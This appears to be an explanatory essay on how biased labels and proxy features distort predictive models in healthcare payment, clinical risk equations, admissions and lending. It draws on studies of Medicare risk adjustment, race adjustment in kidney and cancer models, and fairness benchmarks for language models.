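Diabetes is a clearer case because a blood test can reveal who has it. In the United States, an estimated 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with it. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) used a national survey that asks people about past diagnoses and also measures their blood sugar. They trained models to predict diagnosis and checked them against the blood tests.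 Adding insurance status made the predictions of actual diabetes worse. The models already underestimated risk, and a clinic that used the new estimates to decide whom to test would leave uninsured people even more underserved.

### Paying for Medicare patients

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays private plans a fixed amount for each member they cover. To stop plans from avoiding sick people, it pays more for members it expects to cost more, which is called risk adjustment. The formula predicts a member's spending for the next year from age, sex and diagnoses. It leaves out race. Policymakers have considered adding measures of poverty and other social disadvantages, hoping to send more money to people who face them.

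In *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment*, McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023) found that Medicare's risk adjustment formula overpredicts annual spending on Black and Hispanic people by $376 to $1,264 per person. Medicare spends less on these groups than on white people with comparable records, even though their health is worse. Because the formula doesn't distinguish between the groups, it pays plans more for Black and Hispanic members than they currently cost, and the extra money could fund better care. Adding a feature that revealed who usually gets less care would make the forecast more accurate but take that money away.

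Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, report a similar pattern among 4.4 million people. Predicted spending exceeded actual spending by $691 for Black people, $1,088 for Hispanic people and $1,513 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders. But it fell short by $448 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. A more accurate formula would raise payments for that group, so leaving out a feature doesn't protect every disadvantaged group.

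The evidence on neighbourhood poverty is less dramatic. *Association between community-level social risk and spending among medicare beneficiaries* (Powers, Figueroa, Canterberry and colleagues, 2023) examined the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks places by disadvantage, using data on 61,469 members of a Medicare plan. Among people of similar age and health, each additional point on the index's 100-point scale was associated with $11.08 less spending a year. If the payment formula used the index, a plan would receive about $410 less a year for a member at the 79th percentile than for a similar member at the 42nd. The index explained only 0.02% of the variation in spending and correlated weakly with the needs that members reported. Adding it didn't significantly reduce underpayment for rural members or for those with many social needs. This suggests that a weak feature may do little good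 or harm overall, even when its weight has the wrong sign.

Rural patients are the clearest example of a group whose spending is overestimated but whose risk of death is underestimated. In *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied 4.2 million people, of whom 874,847 lived in rural areas. Medicare's formula overpredicted rural patients' spending by an average of $188 for those with Medicare alone and $1,211 for those who also had Medicaid. When the researchers used the same features to predict deaths, 17% more rural patients died than the model had predicted.

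Among people with similar records, those in rural areas thus have lower spending but die more often. Adding rural residence to the present formula would cut payments for rural patients, while adding it to a model of mortality would raise their predicted risk. Parikh and colleagues suggest adding geographic or social data, or letting the weight of each diagnosis differ for rural patients. They also note that earlier attempts with social data lowered predicted spending. As long as the label is spending, their suggestions risk the same result. Changing the label to deaths would not be enough by itself, since the model that predicted deaths still underestimated them among rural patients. The researchers think people with less access to doctors have fewer diagnoses on record. If so, Medicare needs better features as well as a better label.

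Social data don't always lower payments. *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* describes a payment model for Medicaid in Massachusetts that includes individual and neighbourhood measures of social risk. Its developers checked the results by race and found that it pays slightly more for minority patients. They had also added pharmacy records and limited how much very high medical risk could raise a payment, so the increase may not come from the social measures. Any designer could run the same check.

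### Choosing a remedy

If someone has recorded a better label, using it is the most direct remedy. The hospital experiments changed little besides the label and had large effects. But choosing a label takes knowledge of the field, and any index leaves something out, so a model optimized for it may do worse on whatever is missing.

When the true outcome is too expensive to record for everyone, measuring it for a sample can correct a model trained on a cheaper label. Mikhaeil and colleagues did this for diabetes with a measurement model, which treats the true outcome as an unknown quantity and describes how it produces the label. They assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis, and used published rates of undiagnosed diabetes to decide how much more severe. The resulting predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests. They were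 also better than those of the ordinary models with or without insurance status, so insurance status became useful once the model allowed for missed diagnoses.

The same technique worked well on the arrest example, where it beat both models trained on arrests and came close to one trained on behaviour. But the researchers had given it nearly correct values for the effect of neighbourhood on crime and of crime on arrests. When they supplied wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong value for the neighbourhood's effect also brought back systematic errors between neighbourhoods. In practice, nobody knows these values. A developer can run a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the predictions stay similar across a range of plausible values. If the conclusions change across the range, the data may be unable to support the decision. An ordinary model trained on arrests hides this problem because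 it gives a single answer, which amounts to assuming that arrests and crime are the same.

Payment systems have another option, because a government can decide how much it ought to spend on a group without knowing each member's true need. It could edit the spending data before training, for example by raising the recorded bills of people who get too little care. If the hospital in the address example raised the far patients' bills from 6 to 12, the model would forecast 8 and 12, and the address would become a useful feature. Alternatively, the government could leave the data alone and constrain the regression. Reitsma and colleagues minimised the usual squared error on spending subject to a condition for each minority group g:

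average payment for g − average spending on g = target for g

To set the targets, they estimated what each group would spend with the same access to care as white people of similar age, health and location. For Black members, this added $518 to the existing surplus of $691. The constrained formula doesn't use race to calculate payments. It meets the targets by paying less for some illnesses and more for those that are especially common in the minority groups, which also benefits white patients who have them. The share of variation in spending that the formula explained fell from 12.7% to 12.6%.

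The tiny loss makes the method attractive, and the Netherlands already uses it for people with several chronic illnesses. But accuracy on spending doesn't measure whether the new payments match need, and the targets are a political decision. The money also goes to insurers, who might spend it on better care or just recruit more of the members who have become profitable.

All of these methods change the model's target or how it interprets the label. When none of them is possible, a designer can choose the features instead. Isley and colleagues did this by having a language model score every application on 396 admissions criteria, a method they call rubric embeddings. Theorem 1 explains why adding ordinary embeddings to the criteria made the model worse at predicting the real scores. The embeddings added almost no information about those scores, so C was close to 0, but they helped predict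 the doctored ones, so V was positive.

For their experiment, the researchers derived this formula for how much higher a model trained on ordinary embeddings rates an application when its gender cues are male instead of female:

difference = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

Here b is the average bonus for men and penalty for women in the doctored scores, and 0.91 reflects how well the embeddings reveal gender. With b at 2.5, the difference is 3.9 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Admitting the top 20% by that model's ranking would have let in almost no women. Selecting with models that used only the criteria produced the most balanced classes and the highest real scores of all the methods the researchers tried.

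Choosing features carefully can't remove a bias that works through a legitimate criterion. In another test, the researchers doctored the scores to favour applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Field of study was one of the criteria, so the models learned to overvalue it, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew. The method also needs experts who can say what they are looking for, and so far the evidence for it comes from a single admissions programme. It is most useful when the label's bias depends on something the experts consider irrelevant.

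### If every label is a proxy

A better label may still be only another proxy. Tal's argument about the pneumonia patients supports this, since physicians could not tell from even an accurate record of deaths who would die if everyone got the same treatment. The extra-care programme has a similar problem. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that a hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and that developers assume these are the sickest ones. No record shows what would have happened to the same patient both with and without the programme. A count of chronic conditions doesn't measure that benefit any more than a bill does, so it would be a mistake to call the count the right label.

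The objection is correct, and it means that no one can promise a complete correction. Some labels are still better than others, though. The result in Theorem 1 depends on how a label's errors relate to the features, and labels differ greatly in this, as the hospital experiment with three labels showed.

Designers can also compare labels that go wrong for different reasons. Bills depend on access to care, and diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, but Medicare records deaths in much the same way for everyone. If a group has low bills but high blood pressure and a high death rate, the bills probably understate how sick the group is.

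The objection is also a reason to be careful with new features. If every label is a proxy, the random errors that Proposition 1 requires will be rare, and a designer can't assume that a feature is harmless because the model can ignore it. A feature that describes the patient's illness plausibly belongs in the model, but including one that mainly describes how the patient gets care, or how closely the police watch a street, requires evidence from outside the training data.

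## Should a model be told a person's race or sex?

Race and sex are the most disputed features a model can have. Both can predict how other people treat someone, and sometimes how reliable the rest of that person's record is, though neither measures an illness or a skill. Many people think a fair model shouldn't be given them.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose a different standard, which is that a system should treat similar people similarly. Somebody first has to supply a metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between any two people x and y for the task in question. The system M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it must satisfy

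D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two people's probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and it limits how much the output can change when the input changes a little. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the difference between two people's chances of a yes. If the metric puts two loan applicants 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

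A lender could meet the condition by giving everybody the same chance, so Dwork and colleagues look for the system with the lowest loss among all those that meet it. The lender may choose the loss, but the researchers expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it. The metric should be public and open to argument.

In "Fairness Through Awareness", Dwork and colleagues use "awareness" to mean knowing who is relevantly similar, which takes more than recording each person's race. Suppose two college applicants both score 1,100 on an entrance test, one from a rich suburb with excellent schools and one from a poor and violent neighbourhood. If the metric for similarity counts only scores, they are identical. If it also counts what each had to overcome, the second applicant may be closer to a suburban student with 1,250. Admissions records can't show which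 metric is right, because that depends on what the college thinks it should reward. Dwork and colleagues note that some colleges already adjust the metric by adding points to disadvantaged students' scores.

Few developers write down a metric for how similar two people are, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) warns that doing so for a large population could be completely infeasible. In practice, they choose a label and then argue about whether to give the model people's race. The label then takes the metric's place, because the model treats two people alike when it predicts the same label for both.

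### One column, two effects

Suppose a firm wants to predict which of its salespeople will sell the most. It has their past sales and their managers' ratings, but the managers rate men honestly and give every woman the lowest score.

If the label is next year's sales, the firm should give the model each person's sex. The model can then learn that ratings predict men's sales but not women's, and ignore women's ratings. Otherwise, it will treat a low rating the same way for everyone and underestimate the women's sales.

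If the label is next year's rating, including the same column does harm. The model learns to forecast the lowest score for every woman, however much she sells. A model trained only on past sales would make the same forecast for a man and a woman who had sold the same amount. Whether to include sex therefore depends on the label, because sex can help predict either the true outcome or the label's error.

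### College admissions

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018) used data on real students to test the effect of including race in a model. From a national survey that followed Americans who were in eighth grade in 1988, they selected 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had gone on to a four-year college. They trained models to predict the students' college grades from their high-school records and test results, one with race included and one without. They also trained a third model without race, after adjusting its data so that Black and white students had the same average on every high-school measure.

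They then simulated a college that ranks Black and white applicants in separate lists and decides how many to take from each. If the college allowed 14% of its class to have a grade average below 2.75, the class would be 7% Black with the blind model, 11% with the adjusted data and 19% with the model that saw race.

The selection step used race in all three cases, so the difference came from the predictions. High-school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, but the race-blind model had to apply one rule to both. It rated some students as very likely to get low grades when they were in the tenth least likely to get them.

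College grades are a fairly good label here, and better than past admissions decisions, which would include the admissions officers' preferences. But if a campus is hostile to Black students and their grades suffer, a model given their race will predict lower grades for them. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* similarly warns about historical discrimination in data on college success. The sample of Black students was also small, and it left out everyone who never reached college.

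American colleges couldn't adopt this scheme today, because in 2023 the Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in admissions. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) found that removing race data from a ranking algorithm made results more arbitrary for most applicants. The results were already fairly arbitrary. When the researchers retrained the algorithm on different random samples of the same data, at most 9% of applicants consistently ranked in the top 20%.

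### Pursuing parity with a blind model

Some designers want a model to accept men and women at similar rates without being told anyone's sex when it makes decisions. They use sex only during training, to bring the acceptance rates closer together. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this often works worse than treatment disparity, their term for openly treating members of different groups differently.

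Their argument starts with a person who has a probability p of a positive label. Accepting that person is correct with probability p and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − p, so accepting adds 2p − 1 to expected accuracy. Once the designer has decided how many men and how many women to accept, the most accurate choice is therefore to accept the men with the highest p and the women with the highest p, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. A blind model that accepts the same numbers but different people must have rejected someone with a higher p and accepted someone of the same sex with a lower one.

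A model that isn't told applicants' sex can raise women's acceptance rate only by rewarding features that women tend to have. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. On average, the men had about 11 years of experience and the women about 5, and the women had longer hair. When the researchers applied a published method for equalising hiring rates, the resulting model favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience whom the old process would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the old process would have rejected.

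Few employers record hair length, so the researchers also used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To create a bias, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Interests and country of origin only weakly indicated gender, but the blind method still relied on them. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose records resembled men's.

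An ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind method could raise this only to 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

Knowing applicants' gender makes it possible to correct the label in this experiment, which was biased by design, because the bias was unusually simple. The doctored records multiplied every woman's probability of admission by 0.75, so a woman whom the faculty would have admitted with probability 0.6 had a probability of 0.45. This kept the women in the same order, so a cut-off of 0.375 for women and 0.5 for men would undo the bias exactly. To make such a correction, a designer has to know roughly how large the bias is. If the bias also varied among women, the separate cut-offs would leave them in the wrong order.

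The legal risks of using race or sex openly are a separate matter. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, reports a consensus that hiding such characteristics won't prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that discarding the data makes bias harder to detect. A firm can keep the data to check its results without giving them to the model.

### The medical argument for including race

The economist Charles Manski has argued that doctors should use all the information that helps predict a patient's health, including race. The reasoning comes from decision theory. If u(a) is how well the patient does after action a, X is the existing record and Z is the extra information, then

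E[max E[u(a)|X,Z]] ≥ E[max E[u(a)|X]]

where each maximum is over the possible actions. A doctor who has Z can always do what they would have done without it, so having it can't make the expected result worse.

For example, suppose a scan is worth 100 to a patient who has a disease, and its expense and discomfort amount to a loss of 5 for everyone scanned. A patient should have the scan if their risk is above 5%. Two groups of equal size have identical records, but the risk is 8% in one and 1% in the other. A doctor who can't tell them apart estimates everyone's risk at 4.5% and scans nobody. A doctor who can tell them apart scans only the first group, whose members each gain 3 on average, and the second group loses nothing.

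The argument holds only if the 8% and the 1% are risks of the disease itself. If they are rates of diagnosis, the group with the lower figure may just see doctors less often. The argument is also weaker when treatment is scarce, because treating one patient then means not treating another.

Race can also indicate how reliable a model's other features are. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, of whom 69.1% were Black. Having a relative with colorectal cancer is a known risk factor for the disease, but doctors record family history less reliably for Black patients. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported such a relative, compared with 8.4% of white participants, even though the Black participants were slightly more likely to have the cancer themselves.

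The researchers trained one model without race and another that included race and let family history count differently for each racial group. The table shows the odds of colorectal cancer within ten years, with other features equal, relative to those of a white person with no reported family history.

| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no family history reported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
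| White, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no family history reported | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race averages the two groups, so it gives family history too little weight for white people and lowers predicted risk too much for Black people who have no family history. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk before race was added and 74.4% after. The model's ability to rank Black participants by risk barely improved, from 0.608 to 0.611 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

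The label was reasonably sound. Zink and colleagues combined surveys, cancer registries and death records, and their results held when they defined the outcome in other ways. They warn that adding race may not help if a model is trained to predict a biased label.

### Cancer models without race

Two other studies removed race from cancer models. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used records of 931,186 women to test a model that helps decide who needs more frequent scans or extra imaging. Among women screened every year, the version without race predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as Black women actually had, and 128% as many as Asian women had. Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the original model had put 75.3% in its higher-risk categories. Removing race lowered that share to 47.5%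 and raised the share for Asian women from 6.1% to 16.7%.

The label is good, since it comes from the stage of a confirmed cancer in women who were all getting screened. But the model that includes race catches more cases of advanced cancer partly because it puts far more Black women in the higher-risk categories (58.5%, compared with 24.1% without race). Most of these women will never develop advanced cancer, and some will have false alarms and needless biopsies. Including race also did not help the model tell one Black woman's risk from another's, because it mainly raised or lowered the estimates for a whole group.

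The benefit is less clear in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023). The researchers followed 4,230 patients after bowel cancer surgery and flagged anyone whose predicted risk of recurrence within three years was at least 5%. The table gives the percentage of recurrences that each model missed.

| Patients | Model without race | Model with race |
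|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Adding race made the rates more equal by shifting some missed recurrences from minority patients to white patients. The model didn't find more recurrences overall. False alarms shifted from white patients to minority patients, rising from 64.4% to 81.9% among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients whose cancer didn't return. On a measure that weighs missed recurrences against needless tests, adding race made results slightly worse for Black and white patients and slightly better for the other two groups.

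Khor and colleagues favour including race, but these results support that only if missing a recurrence is much worse than an unnecessary test, as they believe it is. Building a separate model for each group reduced accuracy, probably because some groups had too few patients. The recurrence label is adequate but not ideal. It is based on diagnosis codes and treatment patterns, so it could miss recurrences in patients who didn't return for care, although everyone belonged to the same health plan.

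### What race stands in for

Opponents of including race point out that it doesn't cause any of these outcomes by itself. It stands in for things nobody measured, such as poverty, pollution, late diagnosis or the way doctors treat people. As Khor and colleagues note, critics also worry that using race will make a social category look like a biological one, and that patients will be judged by the average of their group. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, cites research linking such algorithms to delayed diagnosis and reduced access to care.

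Including race in a model can also perpetuate past neglect in care. Adding it to Medicare's payment formula, for example, would cut payments for Black and Hispanic members. But leaving race out doesn't fix a bad label. The hospital program that ranked patients by cost didn't use race, and adding it would have changed little, because the cost forecasts were already about right for both Black and white patients.

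The objection to giving a model race or sex is strongest when the label records how people were treated. It is weaker when the model predicts advanced breast cancer. If Black women get that disease more often because of poor care, their risk is still higher, and leaving race out of the model gives them fewer scans than including it would. But a hospital that only adjusts for race may never look for the cause.

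### Kidney equations

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The standard equations also used age, sex and race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that the equations raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle and therefore more creatinine.

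In the United States, patients approaching kidney failure can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. The race adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate of 18 to 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, so that patient didn't qualify until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.2.

In 2021, researchers released a version of the main equation for estimating kidney function that doesn't use race. SRTR, the US registry of transplant recipients, records that the national transplant network banned formulas that include race in July 2022. From January 2023, the network also required hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost under the old formulas.

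The label for these equations was directly measured filtration, which is much better than a bill or a diagnosis because it doesn't depend on whether a patient could afford a doctor. Specialists still disagree about the race adjustment. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* says it made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, while Khor and colleagues cite research in which omitting race underestimated Black patients' filtration. According to *When equations disagree*, a 2025 study, the new equation performs better than the old one for African Americans but tends to overestimate filtration in everyone else.

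Transplant decisions depend on who is heading for kidney failure, and filtration is an imperfect guide to that. Khor and colleagues mention a finding that removing race from the equation shrinks the difference in the risk of kidney failure between Black and white patients with the same estimated filtration. The equation without race could therefore estimate filtration less accurately but better predict who needs a kidney. A dose of chemotherapy, by contrast, depends on filtration itself.

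### What happened after race was removed

The best evidence on patients comes from the transplant list. In a March 2026 study, Khazanchi and colleagues examined 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 received extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, HealthDay reports. They gained a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, then levelled off. ConsultantLive reports no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates.

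Crediting people with lost years all at once would be expected to produce a jump followed by a plateau. The study is therefore better evidence about compensating patients for the old equation than about the new equation's accuracy. It also compares periods before and after the policy, so other changes at the time could have contributed to the result. OPTN (2024), the transplant network's own two-year review, found that Black candidates' chances of getting onto the list and of qualifying for waiting time had improved.

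*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a hospital where 274 Black patients were eligible for extra time credited on the kidney transplant waiting list. Only 109 received it, and 104 others missed out because they had no laboratory records showing when they would have qualified. Removing race from the formula required no new data, but correcting the waiting times of patients it had already harmed required their past laboratory results.

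Outside transplantation, the effects are mixed:

- In cancer treatment, lower kidney estimates can mean smaller doses or exclusion from a trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations for 340 Black trial patients and ten drugs. Removing the race term from the old equation increased the number who would be ineligible or need a reduced dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.
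- *When equations disagree* found that up to 29% of the patients in its cohort no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the new equation, which could delay their diagnosis.
- *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a 2026 study of 21,617 people in Amsterdam, found slightly more kidney disease among people of African ancestry and almost no change overall.

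These studies count changes in classification. They don't follow patients to find out who was better off.

Another option is to replace race with a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease, published in 2023, leave out race and accept such an index as an optional input. There is still little evidence on how patients fare after a swap like this, but the cancer studies suggest that an index can replace race only where race predicts an outcome because of where people live. Zink and colleagues found that family history remained a weaker predictor for Black participants even after they accounted for education, income and insurance. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* also found that family history helped predict precancerous growths in white patients but not in Black patients. A model given a deprivation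 score instead of race couldn't give family history less weight for Black patients.

Nor does an index fix a bad label. Adding one to Medicare's payment formula would slightly lower payments for people in deprived areas.

### Language models that ignore differences

A chatbot doesn't need a data column for race, because users mention people's race, sex or religion in their questions. Its developers have to decide when this information should affect the answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

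A set of 16,000 multiple-choice questions tests whether models recognise differences that matter. The intended answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the rest. Some questions concern facts, such as whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which US law allows. Others depend on values, such as which of two people, a Lakota tribal member or a white American, should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

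The researchers score each model in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference for which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model picks a group when it should have answered "the same". If a model got all 1,000 questions with a difference right but also picked a group in all 1,000 questions without one, it would score 1 for difference awareness and 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing would score a third on both.

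Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers suspect that training models to behave well teaches them to treat all groups alike, though they didn't train any models to check.

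In tests, telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Telling models to pay more attention to differences made them draw distinctions where there were none.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes another explanation, that models often recognise the difference but fall back on equal treatment because they have to identify it and decide what follows from it at the same time. Its method makes the model do these one after the other, which significantly improved scores on four benchmarks across ten models. If this explanation is right, the models already had the information and needed a better procedure for using it.

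The answer key serves as the label in these tests. It is sound for most of the factual questions, which researchers can check against statistics and the law. For the questions about values, the answers are judgments by Wang and colleagues, who advise users to choose the tests whose values they share, since other people may reject those judgments. A model may score low on those questions because it misunderstands the situation or because it applies a different idea of who is relevantly similar.

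## What happens when a forbidden input is removed but related data remain?

Many laws forbid lenders, employers or insurers from basing decisions on race or sex. The usual way to comply is to delete those columns from the data, but addresses, schools and shopping habits remain. Each of these can be a proxy feature, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute.

Suppose a lender forecasts its losses on loans to two equally large groups, A and B. In group A, 20% of borrowers rent their homes, as do 80% in group B, and the rest own theirs. The table shows the average loss per $100 lent, next to the forecast of a model whose only input is whether the borrower rents or owns.

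| Borrower | Actual loss | Forecast without group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, owns | $4 | $5.20 |
| Group A, rents | $6 | $10.80 |
| Group B, owns | $10 | $5.20 |
| Group B, rents | $12 | $10.80 |

Renting adds $2 to the loss in both groups, but the model forecasts $5.60 more for renters than for owners because most renters belong to group B, where losses are $6 higher. The other $3.60 comes from the difference between the groups, even though group membership is not an input to the model.

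Any model that fits averages does this. If the label is sound, its forecast for someone with features x is

E[Y|x] = Σ P(g|x) × E[Y|x, g]

where Y is the loss, the sum runs over the groups g, and P(g|x) is the share of people with those features who belong to group g. For renters this gives 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.80. Deleting the column takes away g but leaves P(g|x), which is the best guess at g that the other features allow.

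### What counts as proxy discrimination

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this is objectionable. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst point out that the features most relevant to a decision may also sort people by race or sex. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the data contain the attribute more than once. On this view, a feature can be useful for legitimate reasons and still disadvantage a protected group, and no clear line separates useful features from stand-ins for race or sex.

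In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) classify a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the firm finds it useful at least partly because it tracks that group. Prince's (2020) slides, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a life insurer using Facebook "likes" that predict death because they reveal race. In another example, shopping at a men's clothing store predicts car insurance claims because it reveals sex.

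The lender's model causes both kinds of harm. Charging renters the $2 that renting really costs burdens group B more, because its members rent more often, and Barocas and Selbst's concern covers this harm. Only the remaining $3.60 is proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it.

Their definition doesn't require anyone to intend the result. They hold that a model will rebuild a forbidden attribute whenever the attribute helps predict the label and the data lack the legitimate causes that would explain the connection. Both conditions hold in the lender's case.

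### How the attribute comes back, and when it doesn't

One feature usually predicts someone's group poorly, but several weak predictors together can predict it well. Suppose a data broker sells the lender ten facts about people's habits. Each habit is 1.5 times as common in group B as in group A, and the habits are unrelated to one another within each group. If the lender knows only that someone has one of these habits, the chance that they belong to group B is 60%. The chance rises to 88% if the lender knows they have five, and to 98% if it knows they have all ten. Most people have some of the habits and lack others, so the prediction is usually less certain. Still, an auditor who examined the habits one at a time would find nothing remarkable about any of them.

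More data can also remove the benefit of inferring a borrower's group from other inputs. Suppose the $6 difference between the groups exists because fewer people in group B have relatives who could help them through a bad month. Each loan loses an average of $2, plus $2 if the borrower rents and $10 if the borrower has no such relatives. If 20% of group A and 80% of group B have no such relatives, these numbers exactly reproduce the actual losses in the table.

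Once the lender records family support, a borrower's group adds nothing to the forecast. The weight on renting falls from $5.60 to the correct $2, and the proxy discrimination disappears. But the average forecasts for the two groups move further apart, falling from $6.32 to $4.40 for group A and rising from $9.68 to $11.60 for group B. The new averages match the groups' actual losses. A reader who shares Barocas and Selbst's wider concern may think the model has become worse.

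Supplying the missing cause doesn't always work. Sometimes the removed attribute is the cause, as when genetic information predicts the cost of insuring someone's health, and extra features can only help the model infer it. If the cause is measured crudely, inferring the attribute still improves predictions somewhat. If the label is biased, the missing cause may be an unfairness, like the poor access to care that lowered Black patients' bills in the hospital program. Recording it would only help the model reproduce the bias.

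### Simulated mortgages

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested how easily protected attributes reappear in ordinary lending data. The fallacy is the belief that a lender can make an algorithm fair by controlling its inputs. She used 2,000 mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, each with more than 40 variables, to train models that predict default. She then applied the models to another 2,000 borrowers, assuming that a lender would charge riskier borrowers more.

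Most of the variables were ones that lenders have long used, and none came from social media or shopping records. They still predicted whether a borrower was older or younger than the local median age with a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for marital status was 0.9. Gillis regards these scores as lower bounds on what a lender with richer data could achieve.

For race, she compared the mortgage variables with the borrower's neighbourhood, which many people consider the classic proxy. The article says the mortgage variables better predicted whether a borrower was Black, but it gives their score as 0.79 and neighbourhood's as 0.86, so the two figures may be swapped. Either way, a lender that deleted neighbourhood from its data could still predict race well from the mortgage variables.

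A model that didn't use race predicted higher median risk for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. When Gillis also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap narrowed but persisted. Part of the narrowing came from having fewer variables, which makes the predictions for all borrowers more alike.

The effect of restoring race as an input depends on why race was informative. In the mortgage data, one of Gillis's models gave race some weight when it was available, and predicted that white borrowers were less likely to default. Gillis also built a simpler simulation in which including race brought the groups closer together. In that simulation, the lender wants to know applicants' ability, which is equally common in both groups, but sees only whether they went to college, and colleges have discriminated against minority applicants.

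In a hypothetical example, 80% of loan applicants are white and the rest are minority applicants. Half of each group is able and defaults 2% of the time, while the other half defaults 10% of the time, so both groups have an average default rate of 6%. All the able white applicants went to college, but only half of the able minority applicants did, and nobody else went. A model without race forecasts a default rate of 2% for graduates and 9.3% for everyone else. Its average forecast is therefore 5.6% for white applicants and 7.5% for minority applicants. A model with race forecasts the correct 6% average for both groups because it learns that lacking a degree is a weaker sign of default risk for minority applicants.

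Gillis concludes that nobody can reliably predict whether deleting race will widen or narrow a gap. Her evidence is stronger on how easily deleted attributes can be inferred from the remaining data than on what borrowers pay. The Boston data don't record defaults, so she modeled which applications lenders had rejected and scaled the results to match published default rates. Any prejudice in those rejections could have become part of the simulated "risk".

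### Facebook's two versions of one algorithm

Facebook ran something close to an experiment on this. Its Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, such as existing customers, and showed the advert to other users who resembled them. After settling lawsuits over discriminatory advertising in 2019, Facebook replaced the tool for housing, job and credit adverts with Special Ad Audiences, which also found similar users but without using age, sex, postcode or certain other features.

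Both versions were available at once, so outsiders could compare them. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues uploaded lists whose make-up they controlled, for example by varying the proportion of women, and measured the make-up of the audience each version produced. In both versions, a mostly male list produced a mostly male audience. The new version's audiences were skewed by sex and age nearly as much as the old version's. The researchers also found skew by race, though they had to measure it less directly.

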